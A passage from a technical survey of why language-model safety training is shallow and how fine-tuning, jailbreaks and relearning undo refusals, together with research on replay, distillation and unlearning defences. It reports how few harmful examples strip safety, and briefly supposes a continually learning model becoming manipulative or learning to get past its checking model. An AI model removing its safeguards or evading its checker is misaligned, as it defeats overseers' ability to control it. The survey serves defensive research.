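If *a* comes from a French sentence and $v\cdot a=0$, the matrix's output is the same as before safety training, so the model's French is unharmed. If *a* comes from a plain request for a bomb design and $v\cdot a=1$, the matrix adds *u*, which later layers can turn into a refusal. But *W* is still intact, so if somebody rephrases the request to bring $v\cdot a$ close to zero, the output is nearly what it was before safety training. Jain and colleagues found that the activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of safe inputs, and that Δ*W* had little effect on them.

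A small change preserves the model's abilities but also leaves its old behavior available, because it bypasses the original computation without altering it. Removing the behavior would mean changing the weights *W* themselves, and the model's ability to use French may depend on the same weights.

### How few steps undo it

A few steps of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A hundred examples could hardly have taught the model how to comply with 330 requests of 11 different kinds, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. The final rate was higher than the base model's 68.6%, so the attack did more than restore the base model's behavior. The chat model may have been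 better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tried to explain this fragility with a theory they call *elasticity*. They treat a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set $D_1$ and a small safety set $D_2$, and then a tiny third set disturbs it. They prove that its fit to the safety data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the safety data suffers about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less:

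$$F\propto|D_i|\,\Delta D_{KL,i}$$

Here $\Delta D_{KL,i}$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that of dataset *i*, and the dataset's size corresponds to the spring's stiffness.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation. A bigger problem for safety fine-tuning is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, which amounts to complete replay. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the pretraining text, and catastrophic forgetting shows that the size of that text doesn't protect what the model learned from it. The theorem therefore applies better to what replay preserves than to fine-tuning in general.

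Their experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test *resistance*, a model's tendency to keep its original behavior, they saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on text from later ones, and later versions on text from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text always gave the lower loss, though on safety data the difference ranged from only 0.3% to 17%. The comparison is also less clear than it looks, because the two directions use different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

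The tests of *rebound*, the return towards pretrained behavior, are more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models fine-tuned on more safe replies started out safer, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text, which ranged from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

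The result for more safe replies fits the spring formula poorly, because ten times as much safety data should make its spring ten times stiffer. Ji and colleagues attribute the result to the model's greater distance from its pretrained state. That could explain a faster fall, but it's less obvious why the model ends up lower. The tests also didn't include a model that had never learned the unsafe behavior, so they don't show how much faster the rebound was than new learning.

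### Behavior that comes back in both directions

The elastic account predicts that a model returns to its pretrained behavior more easily than it departs from it. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, however, safety seemed about as easy to restore as to remove. They trained Llama's chat model on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, and its safety score fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

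They see this as *spurious forgetting*, in which the model loses access to a skill it still stores, but the safety experiment alone doesn't prove it. Starting a base model's response with a refusal is enough to make it mostly safe, so ten refusals might have much the same effect on a model that had never had safety training, and they didn't test such a model.

Zheng and colleagues' controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. When the model began learning about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it briefly on half of the old questions, and it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even at the end of the new training, such retraining could still restore accuracy to 96%. Because the retraining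 did not include the questions used for testing, the model must have retained their answers.

The study also compared ways to prevent the loss. Without protection, accuracy on the old questions ended at 11.2%. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, raised it to 13.5% at best, while replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 76.9%. If safety training cuts off access to unwanted behavior in the same way, such a penalty would do little to prevent that, whereas replay could keep restoring access.

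Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues blame the refusals themselves. They argue that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode" in the model's output distribution, meaning a reply that the original model would rarely give and that hardly depends on the user's request. When Llama 3 8B's chat version received harmful requests, half of its replies began with "I cannot provide information". For normal requests, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies.

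Models trained to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal learned it in about 100 steps, just as fast as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. On four harmful prompts, the gradient at the network's output layer had a size of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string, and 7.3 for a reply that explained what was wrong with the particular request. Learning a fixed refusal therefore requires a large, abrupt change, though the explanations were also longer, which may account for part of the difference.

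To test whether safety training lasts, they trained three base models with different kinds of safety reply, then fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | A chat model's ordinary replies | Replies explaining the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
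| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Training on explanations always produced the safest final model, but much of that advantage was there from the start. In Llama, harmful replies increased by 26 points in the model trained on explanations and 38 points in the one trained on fixed refusals. In Mistral the increases were about equal, and in Qwen the model trained on explanations lost slightly more safety. Across all the models pooled, the loss of safety was also only weakly correlated (0.28) with how unlikely the safety replies were under the original model. Stock phrases seem to be one cause of fragility, but probably not the main one, since every model gave harmful replies more than half the time even when trained on the best safety replies.

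These experiments also show that safety training can reach deeper into the reply and still not survive later fine-tuning. Adding Qi and colleagues' remedy to the fixed refusals cut Mistral's initial rate of harmful replies from 23.9% to 15.7%, but the harmless fine-tuning then raised it to 85.2%, almost the same as without the remedy.

### What makes safety training shallow

Protection against forgetting, the training objective and early stopping could each make safety training shallow, and these studies mostly don't separate them. All three were present in Lee and colleagues' experiment. DPO applies a KL penalty for departing from the reference model, its objective only requires the model to prefer one reply to another, and training stopped after about 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs, when held-out loss stopped improving. Another team had found changes concentrated in late layers after fine-tuning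 without a KL penalty, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the changes in their model small and spread out, but they didn't train a version without it.

The evidence for the training objective is better. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it almost never gets partway through a harmful answer, where it could learn to stop and refuse.

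Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little. A token with probability *p* produces a gradient of 2(1 − *p*), the same formula as for the KL forget loss, so a first token with a probability of 0.01 produces a gradient of 1.98, and a later one with a probability of 0.99 produces one of 0.02. They prove that this concentrates learning on the first few tokens, both in DPO and in plain supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty. However, the proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, and in the Llama models they measured, the average probability leveled off at around 0.5. At that level, a later token still has about half the effect of a surprising one, and a long refusal has many later tokens.

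*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes an even steeper decline, in which the gradient shrinks by a constant factor at each position, and uses it to link shallow alignment to spurious forgetting. Probabilities that level off don't fit that pattern. The paper also locates the disruption mainly in the output layer, whereas Zheng and colleagues traced it to the bottom layers.

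Changing what the model learns to write can change how far into a reply safety training affects it, which also suggests that depth depends on the objective and its data. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) bases safety training on the model's own reasoning. The trained model diverged from the base model throughout its replies on safety data, but very little on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before making a decision. The model's divergence from the base model spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded, so the change moved to a more useful place but did not extend through the whole reply.

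A KL penalty doesn't have to make training shallow. As shown earlier, KL-penalized reinforcement learning, at its optimum, multiplies the odds of a good reply by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, and this also holds in the middle of a reply. Suppose the old model turns back from a harmful opening once in 1,000 times, and the reward treats turning back as good. With a strong penalty and Δ*r*/β = 4, the new model would turn back only 5% of the time. With a weaker penalty that raises the ratio to 11.6, it would turn back 99% of the time. If models trained with weak penalties still fail to turn back, their training probably didn't include enough turning back to reach the optimum.

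Two experiments support this. Jain and colleagues found small, selective changes after supervised fine-tuning and unlearning, neither of which used a reference model, though their training data did include safe inputs with normal answers, which works somewhat like replay. Qi and colleagues used generative replay when they deepened Llama's refusals, giving 80% of the weight in the loss to the model's own earlier replies to harmless requests. The refusals still became deeper, so protection that covers only harmless requests evidently allows a deeper change. The model's general quality hardly suffered, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

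The evidence on early stopping is mixed. With JensUn, longer unlearning made forgotten facts much harder to recover, but this was not true of three other methods. For safety training, Ji and colleagues found that ten times as many safe replies made the rebound faster, so more of the same training may not help. Researchers could separate the three causes by training copies of one model with and without a KL penalty, with and without examples of turning back, and saving each copy at several points. They would have to measure both how far into a reply the change reaches and how many steps it takes to undo, because Mistral's refusals came to reach further into the reply but took no more steps to undo.

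## Using the same methods to preserve safety training

A model can also forget its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the same weights encode a model's abilities and its refusals, so later training can overwrite either. This suggests a strong reply to the worry that methods against forgetting preserve unwanted behavior. If developers apply those methods after safety training, the methods also preserve the refusals.

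### Does safety fade faster than ability?

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether the order of training matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on two tasks in turn. One was an ability, such as answering school science questions, and the other concerned safety, such as recognizing toxic statements or answering questions without relying on stereotypes. They tried nine pairs of tasks, each in both orders.

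In all nine pairs, safety accuracy fell more after training on the ability than ability accuracy fell after training on safety. The average losses were 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 for abilities. In the most uneven pair, training on science questions lowered accuracy on the stereotype test by 43 points, while training on the stereotype test lowered accuracy on science questions by 1 point.

Part of this gap is probably an artifact. The model scored about 98% on the stereotype test after training on it, so its score had a lot of room to drop. On one set of yes-or-no common-sense questions, it reached only about 61%, where guessing would score about 50%, so a loss of 9 points erased nearly all of its gain over guessing. These safety tasks are also mostly multiple-choice tests, which are weak evidence about refusals.

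Ung and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the loss. As with rounding, the same change in the weights does more damage where the loss curves more sharply, and it ended up curving much more sharply for two of the three safety tasks than for the abilities. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, but across only six tasks.

A third round of training with 5% of the original safety data, or about 110 examples for most tasks, restored nearly all of the accuracy lost on the safety tasks. So the ability training probably suppressed the safe behavior rather than removing it. The researchers didn't check how much a model that had never learned these tasks would pick up from 110 examples.

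### Holding a model to its safe version

*Unforgotten Safety* treats safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. The researchers first trained a base model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, film-review sentences or programming tasks, as a fine-tuning service might do for a customer. In a second set of runs, a tenth of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers.

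The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which Llama 2 7B then gave an unsafe reply. The first number in each cell is for clean customer data and the second is for poisoned data. The researchers tested only the more promising methods on poisoned data.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 76.7 | 6.2 / 78.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
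| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 16.6 | 1.6 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 6.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / – | 0.2 / – | 0.0 / – |
| MagMax | 16.0 / – | 2.2 / – | 9.3 / – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / – | 1.6 / – | 8.7 / – |

Refresh learning replays safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges models after training by keeping the larger of the stages' changes to each weight.

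*Dark experience replay* gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Before the customer's training starts, the provider stores some harmful prompts along with the safety-tuned model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before they become probabilities. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\bigl[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\bigr]$$

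where *B* is the store, *z* the saved logits and $f_\theta(x)$ the current ones. Suppose that at the start of a reply to a harmful request, the safety-tuned model scores "I" (as in "I cannot") at 4 and "Sure" at 1. If these were the only options, their probabilities would be 95% and 5%. Suppose the customer's data shifts the scores to 3 and 2, which makes the probabilities 73% and 27%. The penalty is now 1 + 1 = 2, and its gradient pushes both scores back towards their old values.

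The method needed only 250 stored examples for the mathematics task, and with 50 the unsafe rate on poisoned data was still only 3.5%. On the same task, it cut the unsafe rate from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma 2B. Accuracy on the customer's task fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22.0% for mathematics on clean data. The larger drawback was that, after training on poisoned data, the model refused 9 to 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

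Learning without Forgetting had few needless refusals, but its unsafe rates are identical on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks, which may be a copying error. When the share of harmful examples in the mathematics data rose from 10% to 20%, its unsafe rate jumped to 55.6%. The unsafe rate for dark experience replay stayed at 3.5% with 20% harmful examples and was 4.8% with 30%.

### Gentler training

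Developers can also preserve safety by changing the model's weights less during fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. With common settings, the resulting model complied with 15.96% of harmful requests. Better settings, such as a lower learning rate and larger batches, cut this to 4.62% without making the model worse at following instructions. This supports Joshi and colleagues' argument that overly aggressive settings cause much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning.

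Averaging the weights during training brought the rate down further, to 2.70%. The method keeps a running average,

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

which starts from the original model. Kim and colleagues say that this retains the original's safety knowledge, but the formula doesn't support that explanation very well. After *t* steps, the original weights make up a share $\eta^t$ of the average. In their comparison of settings, the 2.70% result came from η = 0.25, at which this share drops below 0.1% after five steps. The averaging helped, but probably not by keeping a portion of the old model.

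The low rates also apply only to direct requests. On jailbreak prompts, the model gave harmful replies 57.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 48.9% with the better settings and 37.3% with averaging. A plain squared penalty on the weights did little even for direct requests, where the model gave harmful replies 14.42% of the time.

Another option is to leave out the training examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each example's gradient. The largest gradients tended to come from short-answer tasks, where a chat model that tends to give explanations has to learn to reply in a word or two. Training on the 20% of the Dolly dataset with the largest gradients moved the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model than training on a random 20% did.

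They therefore dropped examples with extreme losses, then kept only the 20% of each batch with gradients nearest the median. They trained each of three chat models on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
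|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty towards the safe model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Random fifth of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Fifth with medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The random fifth of the data is the fairest comparison, because training on less data by itself helps preserve safety. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients instead of medium ones made the models even safer, but lowered their scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

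The KL penalty barely helped, even though its reference model was safe, perhaps because the penalty was applied only to the new tasks' prompts. Dark experience replay avoids this problem by storing harmful prompts. Developers therefore need a safe reference model and also have to compare the fine-tuned model with it on prompts where safety matters.

Gentle training preserves whatever behavior the model has when training starts. If developers filtered out examples with large gradients during the safety stage itself, they would probably discard some of the most useful ones. For example, a polite reply to a provocation produces a large gradient in a model that would otherwise answer with an insult.

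### Before or after the safety stage

A hypothetical model goes through pretraining, safety fine-tuning and then a customer's fine-tuning. After pretraining, it insults rude users in 10% of its replies and flatters them in 30%. The safety data covers insults but not flattery, so the safety stage cuts insults to 1% and leaves flattery at 30%. The customer's own replies to rude users contain insults 2% of the time and flattery 4% of the time.

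Suppose the provider adds a distillation penalty on these same prompts during the customer's training. If *c* is the rate of a behavior in the customer's data and *r* is its rate in the reference model, the total loss is lowest at

$$q=\frac{c+\lambda r}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the result is halfway between the two rates.

| Reference model in the customer's stage | Insults | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
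| None | 2% | 4% |
| Model before safety training | 6% | 17% |
| Model after safety training | 1.5% | 17% |

With the earlier reference, the penalty brings back many of the insults that the safety stage had stopped. The later reference protects the safety training and gives the lowest rate of insults, but it preserves flattery as strongly as the earlier one does, because the safety stage never reduced flattery. Without any penalty, the customer's data would have cut flattery to 4%.

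Like KL replay, dark experience replay has this property. In the example with two scores, it restores the 5% chance of "Sure" along with the 95% chance of "I".

Choosing the right reference model therefore solves the original problem only for training that comes after the safety stage. During the safety stage, no safe version of the model exists yet, so developers who want to preserve its French have to compare it with a model that still insults people. They can reduce this problem by training in steps, as with InstructGPT, whose KL penalty used a reference model that had already learned from demonstrations. They can also limit the comparison to prompts on which the old model behaves well.

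### Do refusals and failures survive together?

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, come closest to testing this. They used generative replay to help people who fine-tune a chat model without access to its original safety data. They prompted the model to write safety-related requests, had it answer them, and mixed the results into the new training data at a share of 10%. A separate classifier found that some of the answers were unsafe, typically fewer than one in ten. Fang and colleagues rewrote those answers to be safe and used them for up to half of the replayed examples.

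This cut Llama 3's average rate of harmful replies across five tasks from 6.28% to 0.58%, and Mistral's from 45.54% to 13.68%. In OLMo 2, the one model whose original safety data is public, it worked about as well as replaying that data (0.50% and 0.60%, respectively).

When Llama 3 replayed its own answers unedited, the harmful rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no replay. Filtering the requests made no real difference (5.99%). Removing the unsafe answers as well lowered the rate to 4.99%, while rewriting them to be safe lowered it to 0.58%.

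This only weakly supports the idea that replay preserves a safety-tuned model's failures. If the unsafe answers had been the main problem, removing them should have helped far more. Most of the gain came from showing the model how to handle requests it had previously got wrong, which amounts to new safety training. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3's harmful rate was 10.5% before the mathematics training and below 1% during it. OLMo 2, which had few failures to begin with, did almost as well with unedited replay (0.55%) as with corrected answers.

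The quality of replayed safety data matters more than its quantity. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's harmful rate to 31.60%. Llama 3 was also less safe with a 30% share of Fang and colleagues' own data than with a 10% share. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared types of safety example in a Llama 2 model and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harm score was 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm, 1.48 with 150 random safety examples, and 2.37 with no safety examples.

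No study seems to vary the reference model and then measure how well both refusals and the remaining bad behavior survive. *Unforgotten Safety* counts unsafe replies after the customer's training, but doesn't track a behavior that the safety stage missed. Researchers could add such a behavior fairly easily by planting two habits in a base model and writing safety data that covers only one of them. They could then fine-tune copies on a customer's data with each reference model and test how quickly both habits return.

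Even with a safe reference model, a KL penalty may only suppress bad behavior that the new data teaches. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the penalty can stop a model that learns a narrow bad habit from becoming broadly misaligned. But Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

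### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now usually do safety training and testing near the end of development, then freeze the weights and release the model. With continual learning after deployment, a model would keep learning from its work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, argues that safety measures would then lose their "last-mover advantage".

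The essay describes several consequences of learning on the job. Developers choose the data for safety training, but they wouldn't choose what a model learns at work, and some jobs reward bad habits. A model that works in sales, for example, might become more manipulative. Tests before release would reveal less about a model after months of experience. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining would also help less, because the model could learn it later from a user who supplies it piece by piece. If the model learned from the verdicts of a second model that checks its work, it would in effect be training to get past the checker.

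The 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* observes that many alignment methods assume a single static base model. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raised the issue of frozen weights earlier, although no frontier model then learned by updating its weights after release.

One objection is that the learning may not involve the weights. Coding agents already keep notes in text files, which people can read, edit and delete. A follow-up essay, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, accepts that most of the last-mover problems become much smaller if the weights stay fixed. People disagree about whether text is enough. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights, but an AI that does ordinary office work may not need to invent any.

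Developers could also repeat the safety training. The first essay suggests doing a small amount before each daily update, which would let them correct a failure soon after discovering it. The results from Ung and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since a little safety data restored most of what the model had lost.

Daily updates would make the choice of reference model harder. If the developer compares each day's model with the previous day's and allows the rate of harmful replies to grow by 2% of its current value, a rate of 1% could reach about 7% after 100 days, though no single update looked alarming. A fixed reference from the day of release would prevent this drift, but it would also pull the model back towards any failures it had on that day, including those since corrected. The developer would therefore need to replace the reference after each correction.

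Doing safety training last also gives less protection than it seems to, because people who download an open-weight model can train it further, and a few steps are often enough to undo its refusals.

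## Separating what to keep from what to remove

Developers who want a model to keep its French but lose its insults need a method that relies on some difference between the two, and the method fails if that difference is missing. If the two depend on different weights, developers can change only the weights behind the insults. If the model has stopped producing insults but still produces French, they can train a new network on its outputs, which would pick up only the French. They can also go back to pretraining and change the text that taught the model to insult.

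### Changing only some of the weights

Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the weights that matter to old abilities. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, add a second restriction meant to prevent relearning. They argue that unlearning usually leaves the weights behind a harmful answer intact and turns idle weights into suppressors that cancel it out. On their account, the answer returns because later training easily disturbs the suppressors.

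To tell the weights apart, they estimate how much each weight contributes to a harmful answer *y*:

$$A_i=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This approximates how far the answer's log-probability would fall if somebody set the weight to zero. Two masks then multiply the unlearning gradient for each weight:

$$M_{1,i}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha f_i},\qquad M_{2,i}=\frac{1}{1+\beta h_i}$$

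The ability mask $M_1$ uses $f_i$, the weight's normalized Fisher information on the retain set. The suppressor mask $M_2$ uses $h_i$, which is 1 if $A_i$ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings of α = 50 and β = 20, the ability mask cuts the gradient to 1/51 of its original size for a weight with $f_i=1$, and the suppressor mask cuts it to 1/21 for a non-contributing weight ($h_i=1$).

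The signs explain what the suppressor mask does. Suppose that raising a weight makes the harmful answer more likely, so gradient ascent lowers the weight. If the weight is 0.5, its contribution is positive and unlearning shrinks it towards zero. If it is −0.5, its contribution is negative, and unlearning would make it a stronger suppressor, at −0.6 for example. The mask therefore lets unlearning shrink weights but hardly lets it enlarge them. (This depends on the optimizer. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, which would largely cancel a constant mask.)

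Li and colleagues tested the masks separately on Qwen2.5-3B, using harmful requests combined with jailbreaks. They then retrained each model on part of the forget set.

| Version | Refusals after unlearning | Refusals after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 62.9% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Both masks | 91.0% | 88.6% | 58.3% |
| No suppressor mask | 90.5% | 81.2% | 58.5% |
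| No ability mask | 84.7% | 83.4% | 55.7% |
| Random mask | 82.1% | 79.6% | 56.8% |

The suppressor mask made almost no difference before retraining, so an ordinary safety test would not have shown its benefit. After retraining, refusals fell by 9.3 points without the mask and by 2.4 points with it.

The ability mask matters more for the suspected conflict, because the researchers tested unlearning with and without protection, then tried to revive the behavior by retraining. If premise 3 is right, protection should weaken the unlearning. Instead, the protected model refused more often both before and after retraining, though its refusal rate fell slightly more during it. The differences have no error bars, and the test counts replies that contain refusal words, so a damaged model that rambles would score badly. Still, the result is evidence that protecting general ability needn't make unlearning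 worse.

The method also did well on hazardous knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 31.9% after unlearning and 32.5% after retraining on a fifth of the forget set. With gradient ascent, it rose from 37.6% to 52.4%. But it rose only from 32.4% to 33.4% with CIR, an earlier method whose forget loss Li and colleagues had borrowed for this experiment, so most of the durability probably comes from that loss rather than from the masks. Accuracy on general knowledge ended at 62.8%, compared with 66.6% for the untreated Llama in their other experiment, so the decline wasn't negligible.

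The retraining adjusted only a small low-rank correction to the attention layers, and the study didn't compare the results with those of a model that had never been taught the material. A model could therefore pass this test even if the material had not been removed.

The approach assumes that enough of the weights that contribute to the harmful answer matter little to anything else. If a weight contributes to that answer and is also essential to general ability, the ability mask nearly freezes it, so its harmful contribution remains.

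### Systems that both learn and unlearn

Separating what to keep from what to remove is harder when a model keeps learning after release, because new training can revive what developers have removed. In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) gave an image classifier a long sequence of tasks to learn and unlearn. They protected its old tasks with a form of dark experience replay and tried six standard unlearning methods. After they unlearned one task and deleted its images from the replay store, accuracy on it partly recovered as the network learned later, similar tasks, except with one method that had already ruined the network.

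Adhikari and colleagues instead use a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. It has a short code for each task and produces a different set of weights from each code. To unlearn a task, they train the hypernetwork to produce random noise from that task's code and the same weights as before from the others. This needs no old data, but the training must already be divided into labeled tasks. Web pages aren't divided this way, and a model can learn both French and insults from the same page.

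Unlearning new data can also restore knowledge that a model unlearned earlier. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) made a classifier unlearn three of 100 classes at a time. With a method called SalUn, accuracy on the first three classes fell to 1.3%, then rose to 16.1% after the classifier unlearned three more. Their method, SAFER, trains the network to score every forgotten image higher on some retained class than on its true class, and keeps the retained classes tightly clustered. Accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed at zero, and accuracy on the rest ended at 77.3%, about the same as in a retrained network. The forgotten knowledge may only be suppressed rather than removed, though, because the training target for forgotten images concerns only their scores.

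*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to sort the weights themselves. It computes each weight's Fisher information separately on the data to keep and the data to delete, then treats the weight based on the two values.

| The weight matters to | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Only the data to keep | Freeze it |
| Only the data to delete | Reset it to a random value and reuse it |
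| Both | Raise the loss on the deleted data, using gradient projection to spare the rest |
| Neither | Use it to learn new tasks |

Afterwards, they repair the network by distilling from a copy made before the deletion, with the deleted classes blocked from the copy's answers.

Only 0.06% of the weights mattered to the deleted data alone. The paper also reports that 90% of the network was spare, but that figure mostly reflects its cutoffs. In the deletion experiments, a weight counted as important to the kept data if it ranked in the top 10%, and to the deleted data if it ranked in the top 1%. If the same cutoffs apply here, the two groups would cover 11% of the weights if they did not overlap. They covered 10.03%, so about 97% of the weights important to the deleted data were also important to the kept data, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

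Deleting a whole class still looked easy, but by the definition of removal, it only suppressed the class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the deleted class fell from 94% to zero, then returned to 95% after one pass of retraining, while a network that had never seen the class stayed at zero. A class deleted from CIFAR-100 didn't return, but the retraining was also milder because each class in that set has a tenth as many images.

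Deletion worked less well for a *subclass*, a group of images that share a label with images the network must keep. One network still classified 74% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 24% for a retrained one. Vahedifar and colleagues explain that a subclass relies on almost the same weights as its parent class, so there is hardly anything to reset.

They also tried to stop an image generator from producing nudity. Their method changed unrelated pictures much less than SalUn did, but the share of test images containing nudity was 12.8 percentage points higher. SalUn changes the weights with the largest gradients on the unwanted images, yet changing randomly chosen weights suppressed nudity just as well.

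The methods of Adhikari and colleagues and of Park and colleagues have been tested only on image classifiers. Vahedifar and colleagues also tested on the image generator and on recordings from a remote-controlled robot, but not on a language model. The overlap they found could be smaller in a language model because it has far more weights, or larger because it learns everything from one kind of task.

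### Starting again with a fresh network

Another approach doesn't try to sort the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an experiment on why matching the right outputs isn't enough. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until their outputs were almost identical.

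When retrained on Korean, a bilingual model that had been trained to imitate an English-only model learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized network trained on the same English-only outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. Before this retraining, the two imitators behaved alike and differed only in their initial weights.

The gradient of the imitation loss shows why. For each possible next token *k*, with output score $z_k$, it is

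$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}D_{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})=p_{\text{student}}(k)-p_{\text{teacher}}(k)$$

Once the bilingual model's output probabilities match the teacher's, the gradient is zero and training stops changing the weights, so any Korean still stored in them remains. A randomly initialized network starts with no Korean and can learn only what the teacher's outputs show.

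In practice, developers don't have a teacher that was never taught the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. With all three unlearning methods they tried, the fresh student resisted relearning better than its teacher did. The student's quality depended on the teacher's. In a test meant to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove. A teacher trained to give maximally uncertain answers had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student did.

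Training from scratch is expensive, so their method UNDO damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

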